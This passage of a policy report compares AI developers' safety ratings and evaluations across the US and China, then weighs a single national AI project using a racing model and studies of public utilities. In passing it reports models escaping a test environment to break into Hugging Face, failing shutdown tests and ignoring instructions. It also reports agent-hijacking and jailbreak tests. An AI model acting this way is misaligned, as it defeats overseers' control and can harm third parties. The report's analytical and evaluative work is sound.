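| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | D+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | D+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | D | C | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | F | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | C- | No |
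| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | No |

One company from each region failed, so the institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem, not a regional one. The failures support that conclusion, but the three best companies all have American owners.

### Variation between and within countries

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04. Leaving out Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, only reduces the gap to 0.99.

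US companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread of 2.01, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Chinese companies' scores span only 0.41. A shared regulator might make Chinese companies more alike, but their scores are also so close to zero that they have little room to fall.

Unlike ranges, squared differences take every company's score into account. The eight American and Chinese companies have an average score of 1.39, and their squared differences from that average add up to 4.72. The difference between the two national averages accounts for 2.04 of this total, or 43%. The other 57% comes from differences between companies in the same country, nearly all of it from differences between American companies.

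Country explains some of the variation between companies, but less than half. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce the gap, since only 3 of the 56 possible groups of three companies average no higher than the Chinese group. However, the institute did not pick its companies at random, and the calculation does not identify which feature of a country makes the difference.

Most of the American advantage comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta and xAI average 0.99, about 0.25 above the Chinese companies. If industry direction raised safety standards by itself, it should have done more for Meta and xAI, which are also well funded and face the same federal government. The index includes only one European company, Mistral, which is too few for an EU average or range.

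The same comparison by domain shows where the national gap comes from.

| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap | American range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 | 1.6 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.7 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
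| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | 2.7 |

These averages are rough, because the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain and an F covers every score below a D-. DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47, for example, is an F. Still, the pattern is too strong for rounding to explain. Risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing, is the only domain where the gap between the countries is larger than the range within the United States.

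The existential safety category covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The gap here is fairly small because almost every company did badly. Six of the nine companies failed, including at least one from each jurisdiction. Reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leaders, which did better mainly because they publish more research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

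The gap in current harms is also small, this time because Chinese companies did much better than they did in the other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba both earned a C-, ahead of Meta and xAI. Four of the nine indicators in this domain are sets of benchmarks, which are standard tests of things like whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The other five indicators make the near-tie harder to interpret. They cover watermarks, privacy, military use, serious incidents, and whether safeguards still work after customers retrain a model. American companies lost points over lawsuits claiming that chatbots had encouraged suicide, but the number of such lawsuits also depends on how many people use a product and how easily they can sue. Chinese companies probably gained some from a national law that requires them to label AI-generated content. The gap of 0.11 therefore does not show that Chinese and American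 models are equally safe.

### What earns a company a good grade

Companies can improve their grades by publishing more information. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 compared with 0.58 for the other four. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers evidence on others, so not answering can lower a company's score in two ways. But companies that take safety seriously are also more likely to fill in a safety survey, so the replies may not have caused the high scores.

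Reviewers also consider voluntary policies, including whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, signed the EU's Code of Practice, signed the Seoul commitments, and reported to the G7's transparency scheme. Western governments or their allies set up the last three, so a developer that deals mainly with the CAC has less reason to join them.

The institute also has its own policy views, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject a ban and still test its models carefully. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose the experts and assembled the evidence they reviewed.

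Like SemiAnalysis's count, the index often doesn't distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that does the work but doesn't report it, as the institute acknowledges. The institute also has to assume that official reports are true, and it cannot judge how well companies protect their models' weights from theft. Disclosure still matters, because if DeepSeek tests a model for weapons risks and tells nobody, customers and other governments can't find errors in the test or decide whether to rely on it.

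### Credit for obeying Chinese rules

The Future of Life Institute tries not to treat a lack of voluntary promises in China as a lack of safety. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer promises because the government expects compliance instead. In its Winter 2025 edition, the institute reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese rules require. It found that requirements to label content and report incidents, together with voluntary national standards on risk management, gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators.

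In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute told Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, in identical words, that deferring entirely to government guidance as a strategy for highly advanced AI was "complete passivity". It added that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership.

Both judgments can be right. A company that does only what the CAC asks will label its videos but do little about loss of control. The US federal government had no binding rule on that risk either, yet three American developers built large testing programmes, so the lack of a rule can't fully explain why Chinese companies did so little.

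"Complete passivity" was too harsh a description of Z.ai even in June, since the same edition credited the company with some proactive safety research and measures against threats from internal use. The phrase is harder to defend now that DeepSeek has published a risk policy and Z.ai has delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety checks, as Baptista and Chen reported in August.

The gap between the countries grew from 0.83 to 1.04 between the two editions, mostly because the Chinese average fell from 1.04 to 0.74. In risk assessment, the three Chinese companies went from a D+ and two Ds to three Fs. But their average for current harms rose slightly, so the wider gap doesn't indicate that their models had started to behave worse. The institute had also changed the panel and added two indicators. xAI's score fell by 0.52, almost as much as DeepSeek's 0.55, while Meta's rose. Companies'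 scores can evidently change a lot in half a year without any change in who directs AI development in their country.

### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI runs the same tests on models from many companies, so its results don't depend on what each company discloses. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* summarises the first edition of its Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in the third quarter of 2025. The platform measures the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model gets one score for dangerous abilities and another for safety, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests, so a capable model with weak safeguards has a high risk index.

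The highest risk index rose over the preceding year in all four areas, by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Models that reason before answering were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. In one biology test, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

Risk trends differed between developers in the same country. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in every area, and only these two families always scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. The risk index rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax became riskier and then less risky in the three areas other than loss of control.

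These results support part of the AI Safety Index. Concordia AI used standard tests and the Future of Life Institute relied heavily on documents, but Anthropic and OpenAI did best by both methods, and both evaluators found problems at xAI. The monitor's results also cast doubt on open weights as an explanation for differences in behaviour. Open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, though open-weight models did notably worse in biology. The comparison does not cover how an open-weight model behaves after someone has removed its safeguards.

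Loss of control is the hardest risk to measure this way. The first edition used honesty as an early warning sign, since a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But a model can score well on honesty and still break out of a test environment when a task rewards doing so. OpenAI's low risk index in 2025 did not predict what its later models did to Hugging Face.

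In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. The organisation launched version 2.0 of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase could come from changes to the platform, so the new figures may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages.

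Concordia AI has professional ties to the industry it measures. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) describes Concordia as a consultancy, and Concordia co-wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai. It also needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies. Yet two American developers got the best results in its assessments, and it later published DeepSeek's failures in shutdown tests, so there is little sign that it protects Chinese companies.

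### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has more obvious national interests. When it tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, it explained that the AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence". According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, its duties also include opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. All the 2026 model assessments on a list of updates from NIST, its parent agency, are of Chinese models. The reported June order to stop publishing evaluations evidently did not apply to those.

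CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is nevertheless detailed and partly favourable. Testers downloaded the weights and ran them on the centre's own servers. To compare abilities, they used versions of the American models without their outer filters. To compare safeguards, they used the public versions, with filters on, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. This puts GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage in the safeguard comparison, but an attacker could run it the same way.

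GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how testers worded the request. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when given 10 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, with no malicious purpose stated. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

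GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document for an agent to read and carry out. None of 31 published attacks succeeded. Automated attacks tailored to each model needed more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American models. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 whose refusal training had been removed.

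CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, which makes American bias less of a concern. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

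Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once given access, although the simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. Transformer was right that Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, but wrong to infer that it probably had no dangerous cyber abilities.

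The six-to-eight-month lag that CAISI measured in Chinese models could explain why their developers started serious testing later, but by mid-2026 it was no longer a good reason to publish almost nothing. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models when CAISI tested it in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2, released that June, matched the overall abilities of an OpenAI model from the previous December. Anthropic had introduced its stricter protections against biological misuse in May 2025, for a model older than OpenAI's.

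### Where documents and model behaviour disagree

xAI and Alibaba are the clearest mismatches. xAI has a published safety framework and earned a D for it, better than any Chinese company in that domain. But it failed on current harms, where reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale, and Concordia AI found a rapidly growing risk of loss of control. Alibaba had no published framework and failed on risk assessment, yet reviewers found its benchmark results stronger than expected and praised its openness about its models' tendency to misbehave. A customer choosing between the two by their policies could pick the worse-behaved models.

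Z.ai's record is mixed on both counts. It had no framework in June, although GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well. In August it became more careful about releases, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that its next model, GLM-5.3, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests. In separate tests by the security research firm Irregular, the model completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. Irregular may benefit from alarming findings because it works in AI security, but UK AISI and CAISI had already found that openly available Chinese models were improving at cyberattacks.

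DeepSeek and Mistral both failed on safety frameworks and also did significantly worse than the other companies on the benchmarks. They work under very different regulatory systems, neither of which had brought its best-known developer up to the standard of the leading American companies by June 2026.

None of these measurements covers well the important danger of what happens inside a company before release. OpenAI had the best record on risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute noted that outside testing of OpenAI's model finished only after a period of broad internal use, and recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. The Hugging Face break-in that July began in an internal test.

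## The proposal for a single government-run AI project

China, the United States and the EU each have several competing AI developers, however closely the government steers them. A single national project would replace them with one developer that the government owns or runs. This is the most complete form of state direction, and it could make development safer because a developer without competitors has less reason to hurry. However, foreign competitors would remain, and the government would have to police its own project.

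### Proposals in Washington

The idea reached Congress in November 2024 through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, and all 12 members approved the report.

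The plan was less radical than its name suggested. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Neither step concerned safety. The plan would have added public money and urgency to the race without reducing the number of competitors, since the companies would have stayed in business as contractors.

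*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a case based on espionage. It says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and argues that the stakes are too high to leave them so exposed. Outsiders cannot check the claim of penetration. RAND's warning about the most capable state attackers supports the concern about private laboratories, but the warning would also apply to a government project.

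In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the government a 50% stake in the big AI companies, which would let it share the profits and block decisions that could harm Americans. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that President Trump said he was discussing a "partnership" in which the public might receive "pieces" of the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could produce a central AI that watches citizens and enforces approved opinions.

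Partial government ownership would leave the companies separate, but it could still weaken the race between them. A government that owned half of every major developer would gain little when one took customers from another, and it could tell all of them to wait. The voluntary share transfers that officials discussed with AI executives were mainly meant to pay dividends to households, so they would not necessarily give the government that control.

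Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go further, but only if the two companies fail financially. They would turn the companies' research into national laboratories under congressional oversight and run their data centres like public utilities. Fewer competing training runs would save money and energy, and the laboratories would pursue useful products instead of AGI. However, Google, Meta and xAI could carry on as before, so the race would continue with two fewer competitors.

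### Forethought's comparison of one project with several

Forethought, a research organisation, examines full centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it describes as a rough note. It expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

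The effect on model theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought thinks centralisation would do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have even more reason to try.

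Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. There would be no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. A small group could then use AI that nobody else had to seize control of the government, perhaps with models secretly trained to be loyal to them. Congress could write checks and balances into the project's charter, but Forethought doubts that these would hold once the project became very powerful. For example, a government could abandon a rule that required it to share access, whereas separate companies would still have to sell their products to survive.

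Forethought concludes that the overall effect is very unclear and that centralisation is "probably net bad", mostly because of this danger. The US government intervened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, which supports Forethought's point that governments can restrain separate companies.

The Hugging Face break-in also shows why it helps to have outsiders who can notice a problem. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. A secret national project might have had a similar accident, but the public would have been less likely to learn about it.

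### The race model

The best argument for a single project is that competition makes developers take risks they would otherwise avoid. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this argument.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*. Each chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

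Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *e* and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected value by about 0.008. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team gains overall, so it makes the cut, and the other team does the same for the same reason.

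Both teams keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are each 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its choice alone. The winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, although each team would prefer a race in which both took full precautions.

With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so an extra 0.01 of risk costs it just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. In general, when teams know nothing about capabilities, they settle on

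*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*),

or on full safety if that formula gives more than 1. The next table uses the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to calculate the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
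| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk rises with enmity and, in all these cases, with the number of teams. It is lowest when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has to take more risk to win, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Real developers are closer to this case, because they can tell roughly where they stand from public benchmarks and government evaluations. But those evaluations also find dangers that developers can fix, a benefit the model leaves out.

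Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. For example, with *µ* at 6 and *e* at 0.5, moving from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2% to 0.5%.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that precautions always slow a team down. If customers pay for reliable models, or an accident interrupts a developer's work, precautions can partly make up for the delay they cause. The larger *µ* is, the less a team gains by cutting precautions, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards methods where recklessness brings little advantage.

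In the model, the first team also wins the whole prize, and only that team can cause a disaster. The first assumption exaggerates the reward for winning, and the second ignores the danger that a developer that is behind can still release an AI system that helps someone make a weapon. A single project would reduce the number of developers that could make such a mistake.

Finally, the model assumes that full precautions remove all risk. A lone team, with nobody to beat, would therefore choose full safety and never cause a disaster. In reality, a lone developer could work slowly and still fail because nobody knew how to make its AI safe. Ending the race would give researchers valuable extra time, but it would not guarantee a solution.

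The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the model explains how teams that all fear a disaster can still make one likely. It also explains why companies have added clauses to their safety frameworks that relax their promises when a competitor is careless.

### Foreign competitors

A US national project could absorb American companies but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer race with an enmity of 0.4, and nobody knows anyone's capability. With *µ* at 1, the modelled chance of disaster is 50%. If the four Americans merge and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into one between two governments and enmity rises to 1, the risk returns to 50%. The model simplifies the race by giving all teams the same enmity, whereas American companies may fear China more than they fear each other.

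The second outcome is plausible. The commission proposed its programme as a race, and Trump had the rivalry with China in mind when he rejected a slowdown. Forethought points out that the government would find it politically hard to pause a project it had created to beat China, even if the project had a comfortable lead.

A merger might still help by increasing that lead. Pooling the companies' computing power could speed up American development, which would leave more time to stop and test the most dangerous systems. In the version of the model where everyone knows all the capabilities, raising the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 at maximum enmity doubles the leader's safety level. But China could pool its own developers in response, and Forethought thinks China might do so more efficiently than the United States. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to hold it back by stealing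 its models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Only an arrangement that includes foreign governments can deal directly with foreign competitors. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments, though Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research. Joint ownership could reduce the number of teams and the hostility between them. However, a project limited to the United States and its allies would leave out China, and one that included China would need far more trust than the US and Chinese governments showed in autumn 2026.

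### Public and private facilities under environmental law

A national project would also need to follow safety rules while the government both owned and inspected it. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested how well this works in the United States by comparing public and private facilities that do similar jobs under the same laws.

They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. They adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, local income, state and year.

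| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any Clean Air Act violation | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Drinking-water testing and reporting violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Punishment after a Clean Air Act violation | About 1% less likely | No |
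| Fine after a Clean Air Act violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in Clean Air Act violations are modest in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each. They were also not statistically significant when the analysis included every type of large polluter, perhaps because those facilities had less in common. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its results show several differences. There is therefore fairly good evidence that public facilities break rules more often, and weaker evidence that regulators go easier on them.

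Konisky and Teodoro give a political explanation for the pattern. A company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. A fine on a public agency takes money from the same public that the regulator serves, and regulators cannot credibly threaten to close an essential service. Public agencies also have powerful political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of legal and administrative disputes over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the dam.

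### Nuclear plants before and after their sale

Nuclear power is closer to AI in that its worst accidents are rare and could be enormous. When US states opened their electricity markets around 2000, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at market prices. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at reactors that utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups.

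Hausman found that safety improved under the new owners, although some policymakers had feared that they would neglect it to save money. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and lower radiation exposure for workers, even though the plants were producing more electricity. The size of the improvement is uncertain because such events are rare. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because every shutdown cost them profits. Utilities with regulated prices had less to lose because they could recover more of their costs from customers.

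Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found much smaller and less significant effects. The effect on unplanned shutdowns was no longer significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they raised. Together, the studies give little sign that the sales made reactors less safe, and the evidence that the sales improved safety is disputed.

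Most importantly for a national AI project, this comparison was between owners with regulated prices and owners exposed to the market, not between state and private owners. Research on electricity in India suggests that ownership and market exposure are separate questions. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into more independent companies but kept ownership of them. Unplanned outages fell by 25%. That result concerns reliability, not safety, but it shows that a government can improve a plant's performance by changing how it is run, without giving up ownership.

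### How far the evidence applies to AI

The findings on environmental law apply best to routine duties. Public and private utilities differed most in testing water and reporting the results. Konisky and Teodoro consider this a better measure of management than health violations, which dirty source water can cause. AI safety also depends on staff running tests on time and reporting bad results. If the managers of a national project had promised the president a quick success, they would have a strong reason to delay the tests and the reports.

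The facilities were very different from a national AI laboratory. Most of the public ones belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. A small town may break water rules because it cannot afford new equipment, while a flagship federal project would probably have plenty of money. But the federal project would also have far more political protection than a town's water department, so enforcement could be even weaker.

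Hausman's findings offer some support for keeping AI companies private, but only under strict supervision. She stresses that her explanation depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. American AI companies have no regulator comparable to the nuclear regulator. Suspending Anthropic's models affected its revenue in a similar way to a plant shutdown, but the company had no published safety standard to meet in advance.

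Nuclear operators also do not compete for a prize that only the first can win. They earn money by keeping a proven reactor running for decades, so caution is often profitable. An AI company can gain a large advantage by releasing a model a few months early, and an accident during testing may not interrupt its sales. Neither study can therefore show whether ending a race would improve safety more than government ownership might weaken it.

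If the government reimbursed a project's costs whatever happened, the project's managers would lose little when an accident stopped their work, as at the utilities with regulated prices. Congress could instead tie contractors' fees to passing independent tests, and give the inspectors a separate budget and the power to stop training. It would then have to uphold the inspectors' decisions when the project's supporters asked for an exemption, which it failed to do for the Tellico Dam.
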